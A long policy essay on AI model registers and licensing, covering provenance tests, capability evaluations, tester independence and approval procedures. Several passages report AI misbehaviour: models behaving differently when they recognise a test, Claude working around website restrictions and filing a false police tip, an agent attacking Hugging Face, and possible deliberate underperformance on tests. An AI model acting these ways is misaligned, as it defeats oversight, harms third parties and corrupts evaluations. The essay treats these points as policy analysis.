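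Internet scans can find systems whose owners never told anyone about them. The scanner sends a short message to a huge number of internet addresses and records which ones reply like a model server. In September 2025, researchers at the technology company Cisco searched for machines running Ollama, a popular program for using open models, and found just over 1,100 that anyone could reach. In January 2026, the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 across 130 countries. They had watched for 293 days, while Cisco had done a quick search, and they may have counted some machines more than once because home internet addresses change.

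An internet scan for AI systems mostly finds servers whose owners were careless. A well-run server is behind a firewall or requires a password, and most laptops don't accept outside connections. The scan can often reveal the names of the models on an open server, but not whether the server belongs to a hospital or a teenager.

Incident reports can lead officials to systems that have already done harm, even well-hidden ones, but victims often can't identify the system involved. Someone defrauded by email, for example, can't tell which model wrote the message. Open-weight models on private machines are therefore likely to be scarce in incident reports even if they cause many incidents. A regulator that uses these reports to estimate how many systems its register is missing will probably get too low a figure.

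### Testing for parentage

Once officials have found an unknown model, they can try to work out where it came from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that works because a derivative usually keeps answering much as its parent does. The tester sends the same prompts to the unknown model, its suspected parents and a group of unrelated models, and measures how often the unknown model agrees with each. The tester then uses a statistical test to decide whether its agreement with a suspected parent is too high to be an ordinary resemblance. This requires only the models' answers, so it also works on a service that keeps its weights secret.

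The study covered more than 600 models and used 3,000 prompts for each. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the parents it identified were correct, and it found between 80 and 90 per cent of the true relationships. With more prompts, the test found more relationships but could also produce more false ones, because it began to detect similarities between unrelated models. When it only had to check whether one particular model was the parent, almost every positive result was correct.

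The share of positive results that are right would change with the mix of models. Suppose officials screen 10,000 models, of which 1,000 descend from a model with a known flaw. If the test finds 85 per cent of those descendants and 92 per cent of its positive results are right, it flags 924 models, 850 of them correctly. If only 100 of the 10,000 descend from the flawed model, and the test wrongly flags unrelated models at the same rate, it finds 85 descendants and wrongly flags about 81 other models, so nearly half of the flagged models are unrelated. A regulator could use these results to choose which models to examine more closely, but shouldn't fine anyone based on them alone.

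A merged model is harder to trace because it has several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely relatives rather than just one. In a test with 50 candidates, two of which were related to the model, the set contained both relatives 96 per cent of the time and had 2.1 members on average, so it rarely included a wrong one.

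Hugging Face has 3 million models, not 50, so sending 3,000 prompts to each would produce nine billion answers. Officials could cut this to little more than a billion by starting with the models that have at least 200 downloads. The error rates may not carry over to the largest open models, which now have more than 2 trillion weights, because the models in the 2025 study had at most 4 billion. Both methods work only if the true parent is among the candidates, which is another reason to register the original models. The tests are also less reliable when someone is trying to hide a model's origin, and officials can't test a model they never get access to.

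### Estimating what every search has missed

Officials can estimate how many systems two searches have both missed by comparing the results of those searches. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish are in a second catch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator wants to know how many services built on open-weight models are available in its country. A crawl of hosting platforms finds 600 and an internet scan finds 400, and 120 services are in both. The crawl therefore found 120 of the scan's 400, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the services in the country, there must be 2,000 of them. The general rule is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap:

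600 × 400 / 120 = 2,000

The searches found 600 and 400 services, with 120 appearing in both, so together they found 880 different services. That leaves 1,120 of the estimated 2,000 that neither search found. Chance differences in what each search found could move the estimated total by about 260 in either direction.

The larger uncertainty comes from assuming that the searches are independent, meaning that a service found by the crawl is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the scan. In practice, services with many users are easier to find by any method, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. In an extreme case, there might be another 1,000 services on private networks that neither search could reach. The regulator would still count 600, 400 and 120 and estimate 2,000, but the true number would be 3,000.

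The estimate will be too high if services found in one search tend to be missing from the other. For example, people who advertise a service on a platform may also protect their servers from scans. Bad matching also raises the estimate. The crawl lists services by name and the scan by internet address, so officials will miss some matches. If they miss 30 of the 120, the estimate rises to about 2,670.

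A third list, perhaps from app stores, would let officials make three separate estimates, one from each pair of lists. If these came out at 2,000, 2,100 and 4,500, at least one pair could hardly be independent. Where the matching is good, it is probably safest to treat the estimate as a minimum, because some services are hard to find by any method. Even from a rough minimum of 2,000, a regulator with 300 services on its register would learn that it had at most about 15 per cent of them.

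### Whether hobbyists' models matter

Many people would leave hobbyists alone because their models are too weak to be worth listing, and the download figures mostly support this. Half of the models downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights or fewer, according to Longpre and colleagues. The largest open models have up to 2.8 trillion. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, a model that size needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has.

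A register would also create considerable paperwork. Qwen derivatives alone, at 200 a day, would add 73,000 entries a year. Many of their developers work unpaid and might stop if they had to deal with a regulator. Unaffiliated developers' models made up 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022, so discouraging these developers would affect a large part of the field.

Open models also help with safety work. The AI Wire describes an AI agent that attacked Hugging Face's systems, apparently on its own initiative. When the company's staff asked leading closed models to analyse the captured attack code, safeguards blocked the requests. The staff completed the analysis with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A compressed version is a derivative, so a rule that made derivatives hard to publish could have left the staff without it.

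People who want wider registration reply that the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To measure the lag, analysts take an open model's score and find the earliest closed model that did as well. yaroslavvb (2026) did this for GLM-5.2 in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and found a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability and has separately estimated the lag for cyber skills, while Hugging Face's latest report uses a combined ranking.

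| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网, December 2026 | A combined ranking | 2–5 months |

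The evidence that open models are only a short time behind the best closed ones is much better than the evidence for the common claim that the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's two general estimates of the lag went from three months to four. Even with a short lag, open models can be noticeably worse than the closed models they trail. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, when the leading closed model had already reached 60.

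Even seven months is a short time for a licensing agency. If a closed model showed a dangerous new cyber skill in January, an open model would probably have it by August, and derivatives would follow within days. Some open models are already capable enough to do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3 on the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of their security fixes before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

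A derivative gets most of its ability from its parent, unlike the models hobbyists train from scratch, which are weak, as they say. This is why nightheron could post a dangerous model without knowing how to build a frontier one. People without enough memory at home to run such a model can rent the memory. If the parent is on the register, officials already know most of what the derivative can do. They don't know that somebody has removed its safeguards, which is true of a very small share of the 73,000 derivatives a year.

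### Making publishers and hosts file instead

A government could put the main duty on the first publisher of an open-weight model, since these publishers are few and easy to find. Lambert and Brand list 24 organisations behind the main open language models. For models of every kind, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* attributes 80 per cent of the site's downloads to 50 publishers. Most of these are large enough to fill in a form easily, and they know how they trained and tested their models.

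Thirteen of the 24 are Chinese, however, and a Western regulator has little power over a company in Hangzhou that ignores it. The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe, but exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. A government could also treat open-weight models like imports. If the original publisher hadn't registered a model, the first domestic company to offer it to customers would have to. That would cover many of the important models, because The AI Wire reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion weights are built on Chinese ones.

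A model's original publisher can't keep track of what other people do with it. Of 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, Qwen's developers had published 54. Publishers could write a filing duty for later uploaders into their terms of use, but uploaders often ignore such terms. When Laufer and colleagues compared models with the models derived from them, the terms had changed in 15 per cent of pairs, usually to looser ones, even where this may have broken the original model's terms.

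Large model hosts could look for unlisted models derived from registered ones. Hugging Face already has a field for naming an upload's parent model, and a law could require it for any model above a certain size. The host could then automatically run a provenance test against the declared parent and a short check of whether the upload still refuses what the parent refused. Most uploads would pass without anybody filling in a government form. The host would report only models that descend from a registered one and have lost safeguards, along with whatever it knew about the uploader.

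Organisations that repackage models for easier use could also help. Longpre and colleagues found that three of them accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. If these organisations copied the parent model's register number into each new version, officials could trace many derivatives without contacting hobbyists.

A duty on hosts gives very few companies a lot of responsibility. 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* reported in August 2026 that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. A company of that size would have a strong reason to obey the law. But Nvidia also publishes more than 200 open models of its own each year, so it would be checking both its own uploads and its competitors', and the regulator would need to inspect a sample of the results.

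Strict hosts would also drive some uploaders elsewhere. Nightheron could post the altered model on a foreign site or pass it around privately, and nobody can recall copies people already have. Even so, fewer people would come across it, and a crawl of the smaller sites might find it later. The student's copy would never appear on any list, but it is reasonable for a regulator not to know about a model on one laptop with its safeguards intact.

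## Getting ready for mandatory tests

A regulator with a good inventory knows which models exist and whom to contact about them, but it can't require developers to pass a test until someone has designed one. Suppose the law requires Larkfield AI, the invented developer from the specimen entry, to show that its next model, Tern 4, won't help people make biological weapons. Larkfield's lawyers will ask how much help counts, which test measures it and what score is good enough. The regulator also needs competent testers who are independent of Larkfield, access to the model, a safe place to run it, and a way to check that Larkfield releases the same model it submitted.

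In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which the government would evaluate the most capable models before their release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and found that the law's most important duties depend on test methods, definitions and qualified auditors that don't exist yet and would take years to create.

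### Defining the harm and the pass mark

Legislators have made the most progress on defining the harm. California's law calls a risk catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic recommends a similar definition and lists four risks for developers to test: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. OpenAI's proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it, which could cause long delays. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still hadn't settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

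A court can apply California's definition after a disaster by counting the victims, but testers need something they can measure beforehand. For biological weapons, the closest thing is an uplift test. Researchers give volunteers a task, such as planning how to obtain a pathogen, and let some use the model while the others have only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift.

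Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, reports a test of this kind. Volunteers with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and those with the model averaged 63 per cent, about two and a half times as much. Each figure had a margin of 13 points, so the model could have multiplied the score by as little as 1.3 or as much as 6. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out a need for stricter safeguards and released the model with them. That was a sensible decision for a company, but a regulator that refused a licence on the same evidence would have trouble defending the refusal in court.

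The US government is still working out how to run such tests. On 24 November 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses CAISI, asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a first draft of its guidance (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, a term the government now uses in place of AI. Automated benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark, are older and cheaper. Even for these, NIST wrote in early 2026 that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

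Progress on tests varies by type of harm. Cyber tests are the most convincing because testers can check whether an attack works on a copy of the real software. For chemical weapons, the data company Scale AI published the DualChem benchmark in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way for agencies to determine a model's risk in chemistry. Chemistry questions can test what a model knows, but not whether an amateur could use the answers. Khan finds no accepted measurement for loss of control. CAISI, now officially named CAISSI, says in its mission statement that it will focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cyber, biological and chemical dangers as examples (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

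Setting a pass mark means deciding how much risk people should accept. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a dangerous pathogen and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. With these invented numbers, one attempt succeeds every ten years on average. If Tern 4 doubles everyone's chance, one succeeds every five years. An uplift test might show the doubling, but not whether Tern 4's benefits justify it, and the real number of attempts and their baseline chance of success would still be guesses. So far developers have mostly set their own pass marks. A legislature could set one or delegate the decision to an agency, but somebody accountable to the public has to make it.

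### Whether AI harms can be counted

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI testing can give a regulator what clinical trials give the FDA. Drug reviewers mostly know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have long experience of what liver damage looks like, how often it occurs and what follows from it. Reviewers can also count cases in large samples. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of people.)

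No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and collecting one would require catastrophes to happen. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two problems regulators may face. They may be able to list the possible disasters but not give their probabilities, or they may be unable to complete the list. Testers tend to look for scenarios that people have already imagined. Banks and their regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but didn't test for a large enough effect from falling house prices.

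One reply is that regulators can measure the abilities a model would need to contribute to the catastrophe, rather than the catastrophe itself. To make a pathogen, a person has to choose one, obtain it, grow it and spread it. If experts try hard to get useful help from Tern 4 at each stage and can't, an amateur is unlikely to do better. Regulators can draw that conclusion even if nobody knows how many people want to make pathogens. A high score is harder to interpret, because someone with good instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

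Like the surrogate endpoints that the FDA accepts for some drugs, capability tests measure a proxy that may not predict the real outcome. Cancer researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank also lived longer, but nobody can check whether models with high biology scores cause more pandemics until it is too late. Cyber tests are easier to validate because real attacks are common enough to compare with test scores.

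AI testers have one advantage over drug researchers because a model can repeat a task thousands of times at little cost. If 30,000 attempts to get past Tern 4's safeguards all failed, the success rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1 in 10,000. But if users made 10 million such attempts a year, up to 1,000 could still succeed. Attackers would also invent methods that the testers never tried, a problem drug researchers don't face because the body's reactions to a drug aren't deliberate.

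Another possible answer is a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough in a particular setting. Regulators already use the method for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. The developer has to make the argument, and reviewers look for flaws in it. Larkfield might argue that Tern 4 can't help with the hardest steps in making a pathogen. If tests showed that it could, Larkfield would have to argue instead that its safeguards block dangerous requests and that its monitoring catches the people who get past them. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues classify these arguments by whether they rest on a model's inability to cause a disaster, on outside controls, or on the model's trustworthiness.

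*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes something similar, modeled on US certification of new aircraft types. While a model is in training, the regulator would list the requirements for its release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that it meets each one. The list could differ from model to model, which suits a technology whose risks keep changing. But the proposal lists creating reliable experiments among its main difficulties and calls for urgent work on better evaluations. A safety case requires the developer to explain what the evidence proves, but it can't replace evidence that nobody knows how to collect.

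Carpenter and Ezell's doubt is therefore strongest for loss of control and for dangers nobody has thought of, much weaker for cyberattacks, and in between for biological weapons. A law could reasonably require developers to test for all of these now. It would let a regulator refuse a release over a failed test only where the test is good enough, starting with cyberattacks.

### Tests age quickly

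A law that named a particular benchmark would soon be out of date. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. When Epoch launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become nearly useless for comparing the best models.

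Safety tests can become outdated in the same way. A developer whose model does badly on a test of dangerous biology can argue that the model isn't capable of much harm. Once every new model gets almost everything right, the test can't support that argument, and the regulator has to rely on the safeguards, which need different tests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, expects government evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic given FrontierMath, and an agency should probably plan to replace its capability tests every year or two.

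A score can also rise without any improvement in ability, because questions leak into training data. In its guidance on statistics, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, according to ExecutiveGov. Suppose Tern 4 gets 90 per cent on a published test and 70 per cent on new questions of the same difficulty. A regulator wants the second figure. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a testing platform in which NIST has begun to use data that developers can't get elsewhere. Secret questions stay useful for longer, but outsiders find it harder to check their quality.

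A low score can also be misleading, because models do better with the right tools and instructions. Testers have to try many combinations of them before concluding that a model can't do something. IFP adds that they must read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether the model failed because a question was faulty, or succeeded by brute force. This work is a large part of why a serious evaluation takes weeks.

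### When a model can tell that it is in a test

An AI model, unlike a drug, can behave differently because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92.

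Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) gives some evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated set of safety tests, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, its behaviour became moderately worse in some of the tests. A regulator would therefore have to assume that a model behaves better in an obvious test than in use. This is a less serious problem for tests of cyber skills than for tests of honesty or obedience, although a model could also deliberately do badly on a test of skill.

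The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this can let a model do harm outside the test. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reported that in July one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

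Without live internet access, testers have to build imitation websites, which a model may recognise as fake. Copying real sites in detail and replaying records of real use makes this less likely, but takes more time and money. A government that requires tests also becomes partly responsible for accidents during them. NIST has published practices for responding to incidents in training and evaluation, and an agency should have such practices in place before it makes tests compulsory.

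### Who runs the tests

Most of what AI companies say about the safety of their closed models still relies on tests by the companies themselves or by outside firms they choose. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says this of all AI safety claims, which is a slight overstatement. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also test models, and CAISI has assessed Chinese open-weight models without needing their makers' cooperation.

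If Larkfield picks and pays its own tester, it can look for one that asks few questions, and the tester knows that a harsh report may lose it a customer. The memo proposes a federal clearing house that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. Anthropic suggests similar measures against what it calls "evaluator shopping." An agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, at least in the most serious cases, and a common industry fund could pay them. Random assignment seems the most valuable of these ideas, because testers have much less reason to be lenient when leniency can't win them repeat business.

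Khan questions whether governments need a private testing industry. The United States certifies private firms to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so government employees could test their models directly, and might be ready sooner than private testers. They would also have easier access to classified information about weapons. Combining government and private testing would make sense if the number of releases grew.

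Government testers have a different problem with independence. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), calls the centre "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. But NIST published the centre's draft on uplift tests about two weeks later, so the centre hasn't stopped publishing altogether. The White House's request could reasonably make companies and the public wonder whether being on good or bad terms with a president would affect how fairly a company was tested.

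Under the 2026 executive order on frontier models, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the secret standard for cyber skills and decides which models meet it, which is an unusual amount of power for one official. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), recommends adding outside assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

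Competent testers are scarce, and Khan thinks a credible government evaluator has to hire them from the leading AI companies because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Many of them will want to return to those companies. The agency could bar them from testing a former employer's models and make them wait before returning to industry, but strict rules would make it harder to recruit them.

### Access, security and the right version

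American testers depend on developers' consent. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release, and renegotiated its earlier ones. Under the executive order, participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. Britain's institute has also relied on voluntary access. The European Commission has more formal power. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

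Testers also need a version of Tern 4 without the safeguards in the customer version. Those safeguards may hide what the model can do, and a thief who stole the weights could remove them. Testers also need Larkfield's own results, including unfavorable ones, and someone at the company who will answer questions. Anthropic's framework would give outside evaluators unredacted risk reports and let them publish their disagreements, as long as they kept trade secrets confidential.

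Anthropic would require testers who hold a version of a frontier model with no safeguards to protect it according to the damage its theft could do. Classified tests also have to run on classified computers. Khan warns that CAISI can make little use of the government's knowledge of weapons until its staff have security clearances and other agencies have a way to share their data, and that these arrangements don't yet exist in usable form.

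Finally, the model on sale must match the one tested. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. A company would be more tempted to submit a specially tuned version if its licence depended on the result.

For the weights alone, this is easy to prevent. The tester runs the file through a standard formula to produce a short code, called a hash, and records it in the register. Changing even one weight produces a different code. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can repeat the calculation. For a closed model, inspectors would have to check the file on Larkfield's servers, or send some of the test prompts to the public service and compare the answers.

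A matching hash shows only that the weights are the same. Larkfield could still turn off a filter or connect the model to a laboratory's ordering system. The test report would have to list the safeguards and tools in place, and Larkfield would have to log later changes. Because developers change safeguards and tools often, the rules on what counts as a new entry would also have to specify which changes require a new test.

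### How many teams it would take

Suppose, with invented figures, that a law covers 40 releases a year and each needs a team of testers for six weeks. The 240 weeks of work would keep about 5 teams busy all year. With 400 releases, the authority would need about 46 teams. Epoch AI forecasts nearly 60 new models a year above 10^26 FLOP between 2027 and 2030, which would require about 7 teams.

Five teams would be enough only if developers spaced out their releases. If applications arrived at random, the teams would have so little slack that a model would wait about six weeks on average for its test to start. Two more teams would cut the average wait to two or three days. A regulator that hires only enough testers for the average workload will therefore always have a queue, and developers will blame the tests for the delay.

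IFP puts the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and adds support staff, outside contracts and computing. Using these figures, and assuming ten technical people in each team, 5 teams would cost roughly $26 million a year, 7 teams about $36 million and 46 teams about $235 million.

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, a third of it from a temporary loan, and this has to pay for much more than testing. The president's budget asks for $27 million for 2027. IFP thinks the centre needs at least $84 million to do everything the government has assigned it, and Congressman Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to make it permanent, has suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even IFP's larger budget includes only $13.7 million for staff to monitor the field and run evaluations, enough for about 39 people,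 or roughly four teams. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its government's budget that Britain spends on its own institute.

### Sorting the inventory

A regulator with 400 releases a year can test some more thoroughly than others. The register already holds most of the information needed to sort them: training compute, openness, purpose, and whether a model has lost any safeguards that its parent had. New models near the frontier would get a full test. So would a powerful open-weight model slightly behind the frontier, because nobody can recall it after release. Mid-sized models would get a one-week automated screening, and small or barely altered models would get only a paperwork check.

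The table shows how this might work for the 400 releases, again with invented figures.

| What the regulator does | Releases | Time for each | Total team-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 30 | 6 weeks | 180 |
| Screening | 100 | 1 week | 100 |
| Full test after a worrying screening | 10 of the 100 | 6 weeks | 60 |
| Paperwork check | 270 | Half a day | 27 |
| Screening of a random sample | 60 of the 270 | 1 week | 60 |

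The total is 427 weeks of work, or a year's work for a little over eight teams. Nine teams would cost about $46 million a year, about three times CAISI's current funding but well below the $235 million for testing everything in full.

Shrinking the random sample would save money but weaken the only check on whether the sorting works. If all 60 models in the sample pass, probably fewer than 5 per cent of the 270 would have failed. A sample of 14 would save nearly a full team, but even if all 14 passed, almost a fifth of the 270 could still be ones that would fail. Random sampling also discourages developers from understating a model's size or abilities to get into the bottom tier. If several models in the sample failed, the regulator would know it had drawn the tiers in the wrong place.

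An agency can sort only the models on its list. Sorting also depends on screening tests that are quick, cheap and hard to fool, and these need replacing as models improve. Mostly the same people could write the replacements and run the full tests, so an agency with nine teams would need to have some of its best testers write screening tests instead of testing the models in the queue.

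## Granting, refusing and withdrawing a licence

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal modelled on aircraft certification, sets out a detailed procedure for deciding whether a developer may go ahead once testers have reported on its model. The developer would need permission twice, first to train a large model and then to release it. The applicant in this example is Larkfield AI, the invented company, with its next model, Tern 4.

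### Permission to train

Larkfield first tells the regulator that it plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP of computing for Tern 4. This is above the proposal's threshold, so the formal process starts. A board of independent machine-learning experts and government officials then decides how closely to supervise the project. It would probably watch a newcomer with an unusual design more closely than an experienced developer making a modest upgrade.

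Larkfield's application for permission to train Tern 4 covers the model's design, training data, schedule, planned products, safety measures and the security of every data centre it will use. Larkfield must also predict, with a margin of error, how the model will score on chosen tests at each checkpoint, a version saved during training. It can base these predictions on how the performance of earlier models improved with more computing. The regulator uses them to decide how much protection the model needs.

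Larkfield has a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating a model's abilities means paying for security it doesn't need, and underestimating them may stop training. If it forecasts that Tern 4 will complete 30 to 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, and Tern 4 completes 60 per cent, Larkfield has to revise its later forecasts and, if these are much higher, tighten its security. The board could order a pause in an extreme case, such as when a model matches the best in the world after a third of its training and is still improving fast.

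These forecasts are probably the weakest part of the application. Developers can predict overall performance fairly well, but a particular skill can appear suddenly, as *Certified Safe* acknowledges. The proposal would therefore require a "safety buffer", or protection against abilities somewhat beyond the forecast, though nobody knows how large the buffer should be.

### Why permission to release can come too late

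A law that required a licence only for release would be simpler. However, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments need to intervene throughout a model's life. They consider licensing the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development as well. One reason they give is that models can spread quickly, which lets people get round the safeguards.

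Suppose Larkfield finishes training Tern 4 on 1 March, and on 1 September the regulator refuses permission to release it. The weights exist throughout those six months. If Tern 4 has 4 trillion weights and each takes one byte, the model is a 4-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it in June has the same model that the regulator later stops Larkfield from selling. An employee who posts the file online does more damage still. The refusal in September would keep Tern 4 from Larkfield's paying customers, who are the people least likely to misuse it.

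Larkfield might not have guarded the file well, because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. A company that doesn't know its model can plan a serious attack has little reason to protect it like a weapon. Larkfield could also use Tern 4 in its own offices from March without releasing it.

To grant or refuse a training licence, the regulator must judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and it would have trouble defending a refusal based on a forecast. But much of the benefit of a training licence comes from better security, which a law could require of every data centre that trains large models without the regulator having to approve each training run. *Certified Safe* proposes letting the regulator certify a data centre in advance for models up to a certain level of risk.

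The proposal also suggests that a government might start with approval before release and add the training licence later, once models are more likely to be stolen. Starting with the training licence seems better, at least for the security rules, because nobody can undo the theft of a model. Inspectors can also check who has access to a file already, whereas tests of what a model might do are still immature.

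### Permission to release

While Tern 4 is in training, the regulator sets its requirements and Larkfield plans the experiments. The equivalent rules for aircraft are very specific. For example, each emergency light must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, had 32. If Tern 4 turns out during training to be good at using the internet by itself, the regulator might also require it to follow websites' instructions to automated visitors.

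After training, Larkfield runs the experiments and argues that the results satisfy each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats some of the experiments, without telling Larkfield in advance which ones. If Larkfield fakes five of 100 experiments and the regulator repeats 20 at random, the regulator has a 68 per cent chance of repeating at least one of the fakes. If Larkfield fakes only one, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Random checks therefore work well against widespread fraud but poorly against a single false result, so the regulator should always repeat the few experiments that matter most.

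If Tern 4 fails a requirement, Larkfield can offer more evidence, change the model or plan a more limited release. Changing the model means repeating much of the testing, so a limited release will often be cheaper. Final approval comes with a document that lists where and how Larkfield may offer Tern 4, and any other deployment is illegal.

*Certified Safe* names five main difficulties with its scheme. The regulator needs a complete list of requirements, reliable experiments for each one, and a better way than training compute to identify dangerous models. The procedure could also slow American developers down, so the regulator and the company would plan the experiments during the months of training. Finally, a company could use a model without permission, most easily inside its own offices, where employees would notice but customers wouldn't, so the proposal calls for stronger legal protection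 for employees who report it.

### Who has to prove what

When a safety test gives an uncertain result, the licensing decision depends on who the law says must prove their case. Suppose Tern 4 gets the same result as Claude Opus 4 in a biological uplift test, multiplying volunteers' scores by between 1.3 and 6. If Larkfield has to prove that its model gives no dangerous help, the regulator refuses the licence, because the true figure could be 6. If the government has to prove that the model is dangerous, Tern 4 goes on sale, because the true figure could be 1.3.

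*Certified Safe* would put the burden of proof on applicants, as drug approval does on drug companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would put it on the government for emergency orders. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify such an order, a court could review it, and penalties would run to $10 million a day.

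The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a model's safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose Tern 4 would bring $10 billion of benefits a year and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that disaster is 1 in 200 a year, an expected loss of $5 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 50, an expected loss of $20 billion. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so whoever bears the burden of proof would usually lose.

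*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator that can order recalls is "an approval regulator in all but name", since a company won't release something it would have to withdraw. This is only partly true, because a regulator that relies on recalls usually has to find the problem itself after the product is in use, and by then other businesses may depend on the product.

### When the regulator runs out of time

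Most licensing laws set a deadline for the regulator's decision, because developers reasonably want to know when they will get an answer. The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline.

The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a new drug, and if the agency did nothing, the company could start selling it. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the sedative thalidomide, kept it off the American market partly by repeatedly asking for more information, which restarted the clock each time. Thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects in other countries. The 1962 amendments extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. Human trials still follow the older rule and can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The difference makes sense because a Phase 1 trial puts at most about a hundred people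 at risk, while a drug on sale can harm millions.

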